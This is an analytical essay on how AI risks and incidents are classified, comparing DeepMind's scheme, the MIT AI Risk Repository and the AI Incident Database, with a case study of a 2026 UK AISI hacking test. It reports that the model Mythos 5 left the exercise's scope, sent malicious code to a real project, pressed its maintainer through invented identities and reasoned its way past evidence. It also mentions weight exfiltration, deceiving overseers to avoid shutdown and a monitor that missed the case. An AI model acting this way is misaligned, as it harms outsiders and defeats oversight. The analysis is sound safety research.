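Lists by cause are meant to help a developer decide what to do, so they group risks that the same measures work against. Which measures work often depends on who the adversary is. A list by type of harm would put a cyberattack and a biological attack far apart, but a developer can hinder both by keeping dangerous capabilities away from the attackers. Checks on users help much less against a system that itself works against the developer, who has to train it better and guard against it as a company guards against a disloyal employee. If there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering should usually be enough, because nobody is searching for gaps in it. Structural risks come from incentives and culture,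 which one developer can rarely change.

Shah and colleagues state that the four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and do not cover everything. For example, misuse and misalignment are both defined as harms that go against the developer's intent, so neither includes a developer who means harm or knowingly sells a harmful product. Critch and Russell's last three types cover such developers. Leaving them out is understandable in a company's plan for its own models, but it would be a serious fault in a law.

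Shah and colleagues also give an example of a harm that needs two remedies. A misaligned system recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. If the company treats this purely as misuse, it checks its users more carefully and guards the weights better. That may stop this criminal, but the system still has the same goal and may find another accomplice. If the company treats it purely as misalignment and retrains the system, the criminal can still bribe an employee for the next model's weights.

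The company needs both sets of measures. Shah and colleagues recommend combining them in such cases, but add that some combinations may need measures of their own. The argument from remedies therefore supports using a checklist more strongly than it supports giving each incident a single code or each risk a single owner.

In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposes dropping the split between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mostly mean giving it a bad goal and leaving it to work alone. After that, misuse and misalignment may look the same. Many of the technical remedies are also similar. A company needs much the same equipment to monitor its users as to monitor its AI, and finding a hidden trigger that an attacker planted is much like finding out whether a system will one day turn against its developer.

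Ngo thinks policy should depend more on which actor is involved. Keeping models secret might hinder terrorists who want a biological weapon, but a state with a weapons programme will have the models anyway, and open release might then help the defenders. Ngo's alternative category is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to seize power illegitimately, whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

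Google DeepMind's remedies for both misuse and misalignment include monitoring and access control. In September 2025, the company updated its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). It recognised that a model that can greatly speed up AI research could create both kinds of risk. Once a model reaches the relevant capability level, the framework requires a safety review before an external launch, whether the concern is misuse or misalignment.

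But some remedies for one danger may make the other worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment doesn't have to have this effect in principle, and that controls on AI systems and good governance can reduce the danger. If they are right, a company that listed both dangers under one heading could make progress on misalignment and fail to notice that misuse was becoming easier. That seems a good reason to keep the two headings separate, even if one team does much of the work for both.

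The DeepMind paper also uses the four areas to set its scope, and deals in detail only with misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues leave out mistakes because good safety practice has made severe harm from human error very unlikely and should do the same for AI. They see possible exceptions in military systems and in research that produces a dangerous technology by accident. They leave out structural risks because each needs its own solution, which a developer usually cannot provide.

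These are fair reasons for a technical plan, and Shah and colleagues call governance at least as important as their own subject. Still, their paper has a category for structural risk and almost no plan for addressing it. Adding the category answered the complaint about terminology, but anyone who agrees with Krueger that most of the risk is structural can still object to where the effort goes.

### Intent in a machine

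DeepMind's scheme depends on distinguishing AI systems that make mistakes from those that act against people. Some people doubt that the second kind can exist. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, found eight speakers who argued that AI systems are tools without a will of their own, so the danger to civilisation comes from human misuse. If they are right, the risks listed under misalignment belong under misuse or mistakes instead.

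Shah and colleagues avoid the question of will by defining what a system "knows". A harm counts as misalignment if it has an intrinsic reason that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is one that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. Researchers might find it by examining the system's internal activity, even if the system could not put it into words. If the reason lies in the surroundings, the harm is a mistake, as when a system jokes about death with a user because nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral.

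This gives researchers something to look for, but it stretches the word "knowingly" a long way. A loan system that learned to reject too many minority applicants is misaligned by this definition. The paper's overview describes a misaligned AI as an adversary, but it is hard to see the loan system as one. Defences against an adversary would do little for the applicants, who need the developer to correct the training. The category therefore groups harms that need rather different remedies, which the scheme was supposed to avoid.

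The overdoses are also hard to place. The chatbot's plain error resembles one of the paper's examples of a mistake, in which an AI system mistook a joke about putting glue on pizza for serious advice. But if the model had learned the right dose and gave a wrong one because its training rewarded confident answers, the reason would be intrinsic and the error would be misalignment. The planted dosage tables are bad training data, which the paper lists as a source of intrinsic reasons. Planting them is also misuse if the person who did it counts as a user. The fake clinic is the only case that is easy to place, and it falls under misuse.

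Some newer schemes depend less on intent. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) covers models that pursue objectives their users may not share. It has seven categories and 20 subcategories, and each comes with behaviours that a tester can look for and record without first deciding whether the model intended them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has only three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. A malfunction is any case where a system fails or behaves in an unexpected and harmful way, which covers both misalignment and mistakes. Classification is easier because nobody has to tell the two apart, but it loses the distinction that DeepMind uses to choose between ordinary safety engineering and defences against the system itself.

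*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses one variable for the degree of a system's misalignment and another for the severity of human misuse, so a scenario can score highly on both. The system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights would no longer have to go under just one heading. The paper's model assigns no probabilities to existential outcomes, however, so for now it can be used to describe such a scenario but not to estimate how likely it is.

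## What appears when the same risks are sorted both ways?

Slattery and colleagues sorted one large collection of AI risks by both domain and cause, so their figures show how well one predicts the other. The domain predicts most of the cause for fraud, but almost none of it for the loss of human control over decisions.

The collection is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that the team first released in August 2024 and has enlarged three times since. Slattery and colleagues published the current version, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026.

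### Finding and coding the risks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, an index of academic papers, and seven servers where researchers post papers before peer review. The searches and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and moved the most promising papers to the front of the queue. They stopped after seeing 50 irrelevant papers in a row and meeting some other conditions, leaving 9,343 records unread.

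The shortcut was reasonable but not foolproof. The software's first model ranked a paper the team already knew was essential several thousand places down the queue. The team switched to another model, which found it almost immediately.

The researchers read 91 documents in full and kept 43, of which 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts. Three updates between December 2024 and December 2025 added the other 31 documents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025).

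The original search included only English-language documents that proposed their own classification and covered more than one industry and more than one place. It excluded lists about a single kind of risk, such as unfair decisions. The repository is therefore mostly a collection of general lists, and it probably lacks much of what specialists in fields such as medical AI know about causes.

Five people copied out the risks, keeping the source's wording and noting the page. They counted headings as well as the items under them, so a document with a heading for privacy risks and an item on leaked data contributes two entries. The database also includes both the 2021 and 2022 versions of DeepMind's six areas. Because of these overlaps, the number of different risks must be well below 1,725.

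For the first version, three people assigned the codes, with one person coding each risk and discussing it with the others where that seemed useful. They gave causal codes to 86% of the 777 entries and a domain to 91%. Most of the entries without causal codes had too little detail about who, why or when. The rest did not meet the team's definition of a risk.

### From "cause" to "entity"

The team could not merge the causal and domain lists, so they built two separate taxonomies. For each, they took a published scheme, coded a sample of risks with it, changed whatever did not fit and tried again.

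The causal taxonomy started from Yampolskiy's grid of timing and cause. Making the grid usable first meant splitting its causes into two variables. One, still called "cause", recorded whether the risk came from inside or outside the AI system, and the other recorded intent.

Three coders tried this and could not work out how much "cause" covered, since intent and timing also seemed to be causes. Their codes mostly recorded whether a person or the AI had acted, so they renamed the variable "actor". They also moved the code "environmental" from intent to actor, because they had used it only when nobody had acted.

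Four experts and potential users then reviewed the scheme, and one objected that "actor" confused AI agents with AI tools. A gun, for example, is not an actor even when a person uses it to kill someone. The team changed the name again, to "entity".

The new name avoids calling a chatbot an actor, but difficult cases remain because classification still depends on whose decision or action caused the risk. If a criminal asks a model for malware and the model writes it, both have acted. The code will depend on whether the source describes criminals using models to create malware or models creating malware.

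The final scheme has three variables with three options each. These examples are adapted from the ones that Slattery and colleagues give:

| Variable | First option | Second option | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human: a developer chooses poor training data | AI: a system generates harmful content | A complex set of development tools threatens the model, and the source does not name who would exploit it |
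| Intent | Intentional: somebody programs a system to deceive | Unintentional: incomplete training data makes a system biased | A system may infringe privacy, on purpose or not |
| Timing | Pre-deployment: coding errors leave a weakness in the model | Post-deployment: somebody misuses a finished system | Training and running a model both use electricity |

Early drafts had separate options for "both" and "unclear". The coders found that they could place most of the clearly described risks without these options and merged the two into "Other". This made coding quicker, but a reader of the totals can no longer tell a risk with two causes from a badly described one.

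### The seven domains

The domain taxonomy grew out of Weidinger's six areas. Those had no good place for AI systems that fail or pursue their own goals, for attacks on AI systems, or for competition between developers and weak governance. The final version has seven domains:

- Discrimination and toxicity covers unfair treatment, abusive content and systems that work worse for some groups.
- Privacy and security covers leaked or inferred personal information, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
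- Misinformation covers false statements that a system produces inadvertently, and the wider loss of a shared sense of what is true.
- Malicious actors and misuse covers disinformation, surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks and weapons.
- Human-computer interaction covers overreliance on AI and the loss of human agency.
- Socioeconomic and environmental harms include concentrated power, worse jobs, devalued creative work, AI races, governance failure and pollution.
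- AI system safety, failures and limitations covers systems that pursue their own goals, have dangerous capabilities, perform unreliably or resist explanation. It also has places for the welfare of AI systems and for risks from several systems interacting.

*What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's public page for the repository, divides these into 24 subdomains. The first version had one fewer because it did not include multi-agent risks, such as collusion between AI systems or a failure that spreads from one system to the next.

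The team created another subdomain by separating a system's capabilities from its behavior. Dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons, were originally included in "AI pursuing its own goals". But a terrorist could use the same capabilities, so the team gave them their own subdomain. A regulator who wants to restrict weapons knowledge in models can now find the relevant entries without first deciding whether terrorists or the model are the greater concern.

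### Why the totals moved

The causal totals changed noticeably between the two published versions:

| Variable | Option | 2024 (777 risks) | 2026 (1,725 risks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 51% | 42% |
| | Human | 34% | 38% |
| | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
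| | Other | 24% | 25% |

In 2024, Slattery and colleagues reported that sources attributed a majority of risks to AI. The supplement to the 2026 paper still uses the word "majority", but the figure is now 42%, which is less than half.

The totals still include the old entries, so the newer documents must differ from the older ones by more than the change in the totals. If the team kept its original codes and could code a similar share of the new entries, roughly 41% of the additions have humans as the cause and 35% have AI. In the first version, AI led humans by 17 points.

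Intentional harm by humans accounted for about 23% of entries in both the 2024 and 2026 versions, while unintentional harm by AI fell from about 27% to 20%. In 2024, the most common combination of actor, intent and timing was an AI system causing unintentional harm after deployment, just ahead of a human causing intentional harm after deployment, but by 2026 the order had reversed.

The team read different documents, so the changes don't mean that AI systems became less accident-prone. A few documents with many entries can change the totals a lot because every entry counts equally. The original 43 documents contributed an average of 18 entries each. The nine that the MIT AI Risk Initiative added in April 2025 contributed about 600 in total, an average of more than 60 each.

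The coded cause also varies by document. The coders marked every risk they could code in a 2024 document by Marchal and others as human and intentional, and every risk in a 2024 document by Vidgen and others as caused by AI, with the intent unclear. Yet both documents cover disinformation and the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons. So the same type of danger can have a different "cause" depending on whether the author was thinking about what people do with AI or what the AI produces.

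The percentages therefore reflect how authors describe risks, not how often harms occur or how severe they are. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, a news story about the first version, explained the figures as "it's the machine's fault". It would have been fairer to say that researchers writing about AI risk often described the machine as the cause.

Timing is also easy to misread, because the code records when a risk occurs, and people can often prevent it much earlier, as with the chatbot's wrong dose. Only 13% of entries are marked pre-deployment, but that doesn't mean work before release matters little.

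Small differences between the totals also deserve little weight because only one person coded each risk and nobody outside the team validated the results. The team did check whether two people agreed on which documents to include, and they mostly did. In the 2026 totals, the share of risks attributed to AI is four percentage points higher than the share attributed to humans. A second coder with a slightly different idea of what "caused by AI" means could plausibly have erased that gap.

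### Where type predicts cause

Some domains have a typical cause. In the 2026 figures, 81% of entries on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation list a human as the cause, and 82% list the risk as intentional. For false or misleading information, 87% of entries list AI as the cause.

These results partly follow from the definitions, so they are weaker evidence that the two taxonomies agree than they appear. Fraud is intentional in the ordinary sense of the word, and its subdomain belongs to a domain called "malicious actors". The definition of false or misleading information specifies that the AI system produces it "inadvertently", so the coder has to put deliberate falsehoods in a different subdomain. The domain taxonomy has thus sorted these two subdomains partly by cause before anyone adds a causal code, much as DeepMind's six areas did.

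More surprisingly, the figures for fraud are not close to 100%. The exceptions probably come from sources that describe a model's ability, such as imitating a relative's voice, without mentioning who would use it, though a fraud investigator would see the same crime either way.

Slattery and colleagues say the common causes of false information include noisy training data, outdated knowledge and training that encourages a model to flatter its users. Developers choose the data and the training methods, so the coders could have marked many of the entries in the 87% as human if the source had traced the cause one step further back.

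Knowing that a risk involves the loss of human agency and autonomy is almost no help in predicting its cause. Of the 2026 entries in this domain, 26% are classed as human-caused, 24% as AI-caused and 50% as other. The 2024 figures were nearly the same, so the larger sample made little difference here.

The even split makes sense, because the subdomain covers both people who hand over important decisions and AI systems whose decisions reduce human control. Suppose a bank's managers gradually stop questioning an AI system's loan decisions. The managers delegated too much, the system made the decisions, and competition may have left the bank little time to check them. One author could reasonably blame the managers and another the system.

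The half marked "other" could mean that people and AI systems often cause this loss together, which would be an important finding, or that authors write vaguely about it. In the first version, the largest group of these entries, 32%, had "other" for both entity and intent, which suggests that vague writing explains much of the half. But the team merged "both" and "unclear" into "other", so finding out requires rereading the entries.

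### Searching by intent

Users can filter the database by any of the causal codes. Filtering for "intentional" brings up criminals, hostile states and other people who mean harm, but also misaligned AI, which a regulator might not expect. Of the entries about AI pursuing its own goals, 52% are marked intentional.

This follows from the definition of intent, under which an expected outcome counts as intentional even when the goal is the AI's own. If a system deceives its overseers to avoid being shut down, the deception counts as intentional even though its developers did not want it.

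The team seems to have changed its approach, because when it first adapted Yampolskiy's grid, it treated a system that became dangerous on its own as an unintentional risk. Google DeepMind's scheme defines misalignment by the developer's intent, so it counts the same deception as harm the developer did not intend. Anyone who combines figures from the two schemes needs to check whose intent each scheme records.

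Humans are listed as the cause in about two-thirds of the intentional entries and AI in roughly a quarter, with the rest under "other". A police force that filtered for intent alone would therefore have to remove many entries that list AI as the cause. A laboratory that used the same filter to look for misalignment would miss nearly half of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals, either because the source described the behaviour as an unexpected result of training or because it did not mention intent.

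A filter for "human" and "intentional" together works better for the police. The first version of the repository shows how much of each relevant subdomain this would catch:

| Subdomain | Entries marked both human and intentional, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 87% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 78% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 73% |
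| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | 64% |

The filter still misses more than a quarter of the entries on disinformation and surveillance. The separate totals for 2026 imply that it now misses between 19% and 37% of the entries on fraud, depending on how many lack both a human cause and intent.

It also leaves out human carelessness. About 9% of all entries list a human as the unintentional cause of a risk, such as an engineer who overlooks a bug. Police may not need these entries, but a safety regulator would, because much of its work involves careless companies.

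The results would also include some conduct that is neither criminal nor malicious. An employer who replaces staff with AI to save money expects people to lose their jobs. If the source describes the job losses as expected, they count as human and intentional under the definition and appear next to fraud and bioweapons. Whoever uses the filter would have to decide separately which intentional acts are wrong.

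For most practical searches, it is probably better to choose a domain first and then sort the results by causal code. Slattery and colleagues suggest this for discrimination, to separate systems designed to be biased from systems that became biased by accident. A fraud investigator who selects the fraud subdomain will see entries that mention only a model's capabilities as well as entries that mention criminals.

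Domains have also become the main entry point to the team's newer tools. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* describes a website where researchers can pick a domain or subdomain and see its risks, incidents and governance documents side by side.

A search that starts with the domain can also miss relevant entries, because each entry appears only under its closest subdomain. Someone interested in false claims about vaccines should search both the misinformation and malicious actors domains.

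### Training for people, standards for machines

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use the causal codes to choose a remedy, such as training requirements for risks that humans cause and technical standards for risks that AI causes.

The first half of this suggestion works well for mistakes. Training could help an engineer who chooses poor data, or a nurse who trusts a chatbot too much. But about 60% of the human-caused entries in the database describe intentional risks, and only about a quarter describe unintentional ones. Training will not stop people who intend harm, such as fraudsters. It might help bank staff recognise a cloned voice, but they are potential victims of the fraud, not its cause.

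Technical standards may do more against deliberate misuse than training does. A standard could require a company to make its model refuse requests for malware, or to watch for accounts that run thousands of identical scams. Google DeepMind lists both among its measures against misuse. Because the cause of misuse is a person, a regulator who matched the remedy to the entity code would overlook them.

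The second half is more convincing. If a chatbot gives wrong doses, a standard for testing medical answers is an obvious response. But the developer, not the model, has to comply with that standard, and may need trained staff to do so. Since the developer also chose the training data, a regulator could require better training for engineers even when the database lists AI as the cause.

The suggestion becomes more useful if the regulator considers intent along with entity. Training suits unintentional human errors, standards suit unreliable systems, and deliberate human harm also needs enforcement and limits on access. The regulator should still read the original entry before choosing, because the code may reflect only how an author phrased a sentence. Two authors could describe the same biased hiring system, one blaming the model and the other the people who built it, and the applicants would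 need the same protection either way.

About a fifth of entries have "other" as the entity, including half of those on loss of human agency, and the suggestion includes no remedy for them. The bank whose managers stopped questioning its AI system might need training for the managers, a technical standard for the system, and a rule that someone with the time and authority to disagree must review each refused loan.

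## Can real incidents be classified consistently?

Incidents should be easier to classify than risks, because they have already happened and the reports usually identify a system, a victim and a date. Many lists of risks leave out who would cause the harm. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about harm involving AI, is a good place to check this because it applies three taxonomies to the same events.

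The people and organisations that contribute the taxonomies remain responsible for them, according to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*. The three are:

- The CSET AI Harm Taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It classifies harms that matter to policymakers and records the sector where the system was in use. It also records whether the harm fell more heavily on people of a particular race, sex or other group.
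- Goals, Methods and Failures is for engineers. It records what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically, as far as anyone knows.
- The MIT taxonomy records the domain, entity, intent and timing.

The CSET scheme classifies the case of the patient who overdosed on a chatbot's advice as a physical harm in the health sector. Goals, Methods and Failures lists the goal as answering questions, the method as a language model, and the technical failure as a false statement. MIT's scheme classifies the case as misinformation that an AI caused unintentionally after deployment. If an investigator later found that somebody had planted the false dosage tables, the technical failure and the MIT codes would change, but the CSET entry could stay the same.

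### Coding by language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project of the team behind the risk repository, uses a language model to classify incidents because reading every report by hand takes too long. The company Arcola AI built and runs the system, which gives the model written criteria and the raw reports on an incident. The model then picks one domain, one subdomain and one value each for entity, intent and timing.

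The model also rates the incident on 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and damage to property, each on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the types come from the CSET scheme. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, the team added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge) and child sexual exploitation and abuse. One incident can score on several types, so a fraud that leaves a victim with less money and trouble sleeping counts under both financial and psychological harm.

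The AI Incident Database shows causal codes for 988 incidents, along with its five largest domains:

| Variable | Value | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 699 | 71% |
| | Human | 281 | 28% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 560 | 57% |
| | Intentional | 416 | 42% |
| | Other | 12 | 1% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 958 | 97% |
| | Pre-deployment | 22 | 2% |
| | Other | 8 | 1% |
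| Domain | Malicious actors and misuse | 283 | 29% |
| | AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 | 26% |
| | Discrimination and toxicity | 219 | 22% |
| | Misinformation | 109 | 11% |
| | Privacy and security | 76 | 8% |

In the risk repository, 20% of entries have "Other" as the entity, compared with 1% of the incidents here. Real events are probably clearer, but a language model may also be less likely than a person to choose "Other" when the entity is unclear.

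The totals include 416 intentional incidents, but only 281 incidents with a human as the entity and eight with "Other". Even if all of those were intentional, at least 127 incidents must be coded as intentional acts by an AI. Yet at most eight can be cases of an AI pursuing its own goals, because that subdomain belongs to the domain for system failures, where 253 of the 261 incidents are under "lack of capability or robustness".

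The most likely explanation is that the model often coded the AI as the actor but took the intent from a person. If a fraudster clones a voice, for example, the AI made the recording and the fraudster wanted the money. Each code is defensible by itself, but anyone who filtered for "AI" and "intentional" to find misaligned systems would mostly get other kinds of incidents.

In the tracker's data, the share of incidents that were intentional rose every year from 2021 to 2025, as did the share caused by humans, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. The share involving unreliable systems fell. Tools that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, and easily made fakes probably explain much of the shift towards human intent.

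### What nobody reports

The database depends on submissions from the public and outside experts. Much of this material is news coverage, and the AI Incident Database itself warns that its counts are incomplete and that press bias may affect which incidents get covered. A fake video of a politician is easy to write about, while a chatbot getting a date wrong was news in 2022 but no longer is. The falling share of incidents involving unreliable systems may therefore partly reflect what editors find interesting.

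Companies also have to look for some incidents before anyone can report them. In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases where a model had broken into outside systems. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in a batch of records the search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found no others as serious. Until July, no public count would have included any of these cases. Outsiders seldom see what happens in a test, which is one reason to distrust the tiny share of incidents recorded as pre-deployment.

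Diffuse harms are missing for a different reason. The tracker rates individual incidents, so it cannot capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. If publishers give their translators slightly less work every year, reporters cannot point to a day when it happened. The delivery drivers whom Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit complained about a pay formula, which is hard to turn into a dated event with a named victim. If all 988 incidents have a domain, only 40 fall in the two domains outside the top five, which cover human-computer interaction and all socioeconomic and environmental harms. A ministry that ranked risks by number of incidents would therefore put unemployment near the bottom.

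### Two experts and ten incidents

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of whether language models classify incidents as consistently as people do. The team chose 10 incidents, one from each of MIT's seven domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research classified them separately, working only from the raw reports and the instructions given to the models. They used five schemes: the domains, the subdomains, the causal taxonomy, the severity of ten types of harm, and the risk levels in the EU's AI Act.

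For the schemes with an ordered scale, the team measured agreement with a weighted kappa. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was 0.31 on the severity of harm ("fair" by the usual convention) and 0.56 on the AI Act's risk levels ("moderate").

The low score for severity is surprising, since the damage is supposed to be the visible part of an incident. The statistic may exaggerate the problem. Each incident got ten ratings, one for each kind of harm, and most were probably negligible because few events do ten kinds of harm. When most ratings are the same, kappa can be low even if two raters usually agree. Still, it would be unwise to rely heavily on the difference between a "moderate" harm and the next level up when only one expert has rated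 it.

After reviewing the incidents separately, the experts discussed their disagreements and agreed on a code for each question. The team then compared eight language models' answers with this consensus. On the causal taxonomy, all eight models agreed with the consensus clearly more often than the two experts had agreed with each other. Most models did about as well as the experts on domains, and any that did worse on subdomains fell short by about one incident.

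This test was fairly easy to pass because it compared the model's agreement with the consensus to the reviewers' agreement with each other. Suppose two reviewers agree on 70% of the codes and settle every disagreement by adopting one of their two answers. Each reviewer then matches the consensus 85% of the time on average. A model that matched it 75% of the time would beat the human baseline of 70% but still do worse than the average reviewer.

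Ten incidents is also a very small sample. If two coders agree on seven out of ten, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The causal figures are based on 30 codes, three for each incident, which is better but still not many.

The eight models did worst on the AI Act's risk levels, where four of them did worse than chance. After the team rewrote the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five schemes. But the team had used the same 10 incidents to find the problems in the instructions, so the improvement may be smaller on new incidents. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back for checking.

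Opus 4.6 also gave the same answer 94% of the time when the team ran it three times on the same incident, compared with 69% for the least consistent model. That makes the tracker's results easier to reproduce, though consistent answers can still be wrong. The pilot is encouraging about routine cases but much less informative about events whose causes the experts dispute.

### The July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took action against real people or organisations unconnected to the exercise in 10 of those runs.

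Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that the institute counted. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm.

The institute had left internet access on so that the models could download tools. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, to measure the most the models could do. Nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and the runs had no purpose-built monitoring. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped everything within about an hour.

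**Entity** could be coded more than one way under MIT's rules, which go by whatever the source presents as the main cause. *Scientific American*'s *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who argues that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in this and similar incidents at other organisations. A coder with only that article would enter "human". The institute's own *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats the model's behaviour as a contributing cause alongside weak security, so a coder using that report might enter "AI" or "Other".

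"AI" seems the best choice. The other six models had the same open connection and no filters, but only one of their 79 runs went out of bounds, compared with nine of Mythos 5's 43. The comparison is imperfect because an error in some runs made the task appear to have no permitted solution, and those runs may not have been spread evenly across the models. But the institute also saw the behaviour in runs where the model had what it needed to solve the task properly.

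Later experiments support this. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute built 100 simulated hacking exercises in which the model could reach an unrelated outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% for Claude Opus 5. The July attack could not have reached anybody if the institute had closed the connection, but the institute's decisions don't explain why Mythos 5 attacked so much more often than the other two models in the experiments.

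**Intent.** Whether the attack was intentional depends largely on which entity is treated as the cause. If it is the people at the institute, the attack was unintentional, because they neither wanted nor expected it. If it is the model, the attack was intentional under MIT's definition, which requires only that the outcome be an expected result of pursuing a goal. Deceiving the maintainer was a step in the model's plan, so it was an expected outcome.

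However, Mythos 5 stated during the run that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it was sincerely mistaken, harm to a real person would have been unexpected. To test this, Järviniemi and colleagues went back to the point just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary it was using to keep track of its work. These additions made it clearer that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. The researchers then let copies of the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and asked other copies direct questions.

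With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in 25 of 25 trials. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25.

The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers it cited a file showing that the project used an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use one. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that let the model carry on, a pattern they call "motivated reasoning". Their evidence comes largely from the model's own statements, in simulations of one kind of task, and they say it is unclear how to verify such statements. Even so, the evidence makes an honest mistake unlikely, so "intentional" is the better code if the entity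 is the AI.

**Timing.** MIT counts a system as deployed if end users are using it, and as not yet deployed if only its developers are. A tester at a government institute is neither an end user nor a developer. Anthropic had deployed Mythos 5 in June, which favours "post-deployment". But the institute says the versions it tested, which had no filters, are not commercially available, and that favours "pre-deployment". The definition does not cover effects on outsiders, and the maintainer was not a user of Mythos 5.

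"Post-deployment" is probably technically correct, since the same model was already in use, but it is a bit misleading because a reader would picture a customer. Anthropic's own incidents show how much the label depends on a technicality. In one, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package during a hacking exercise, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic regularly runs those exercises before release, so that incident would count as pre-deployment even though it reached more outsiders than the British one.

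**Domain.** MIT puts cyberattacks under "malicious actors and misuse", whose definition begins with people using AI systems to develop weapons. But the institute asked for hacking only inside a simulated network, and nobody there was malicious. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" fits better, because its definition covers systems that act against their users' goals and specifically mentions deception. Despite its name, the category doesn't require a model to have goals of its own, so it can include Mythos 5, which was trying to finish the exercise.

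A coder who picked "cyberattack" would still have a reasonable case, since that is what the maintainer faced. By the AI Incident Database's figures, the cyberattacks and weapons subdomain has at most six incidents and the misalignment subdomain at most eight, so a single event can noticeably change either total. The totals also depend on what counts as one event. The institute regards its 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, while Anthropic counted four runs against the same target as one incident. A coder who entered each run separately could more than double the number of misalignment cases.

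The labels lead to different responses:

| Label | Response it suggests |
|---|---|
| Entity: AI | Retrain the model, and test for the behaviour before release |
| Entity: human | Restrict network access, watch tests as they run, and check that tasks can be solved as intended |
| Intent: intentional | Assume that the model may work around its limits, and don't rely on its stated reasons |
| Intent: unintentional | Give clearer instructions about what is out of bounds |
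| Timing: pre-deployment | Set security rules for developers and outside testers |
| Timing: post-deployment | Monitor customers' use, and prepare to withdraw the model |
| Domain: cyberattack | Filter hacking requests and limit who gets access |
| Domain: misalignment | Improve training and oversight of the model itself |

The institute has mostly worked on the second row, with tighter network controls and live monitoring, while also investigating the model. Doing only one would have been a mistake, because retraining the model might not have worked and a secure test environment would not protect a customer who later gives the model internet access.

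A safeguard against one category of risk can also work against another, as when a filter for human misuse stops a misaligned model. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three of its main incidents, although they are meant to stop human misuse. A newer monitor is aimed at misalignment and checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

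The severity rating can also hide near misses, because it measures only the harm done. An incident with no reported harm of a given type is rated "negligible" for that type. Nobody has found any real harm from the July test, so a user who filtered the tracker for serious harm would probably never see it. Yet the institute says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result. Aviation regulators study near misses for this reason.

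### When the explanation changes

A database can also go out of date because the people investigating an incident change their minds. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed its own three incidents mainly to a misunderstanding with the partner that had built the exercises. The partner's setup was connected to the internet by mistake, the models had been told that it wasn't, and they treated real systems as part of the exercise. The company considered this closer to an operational failure, so a coder would have entered "human" and "unintentional".

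By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September the company published a full assessment that described the behaviour as misalignment. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

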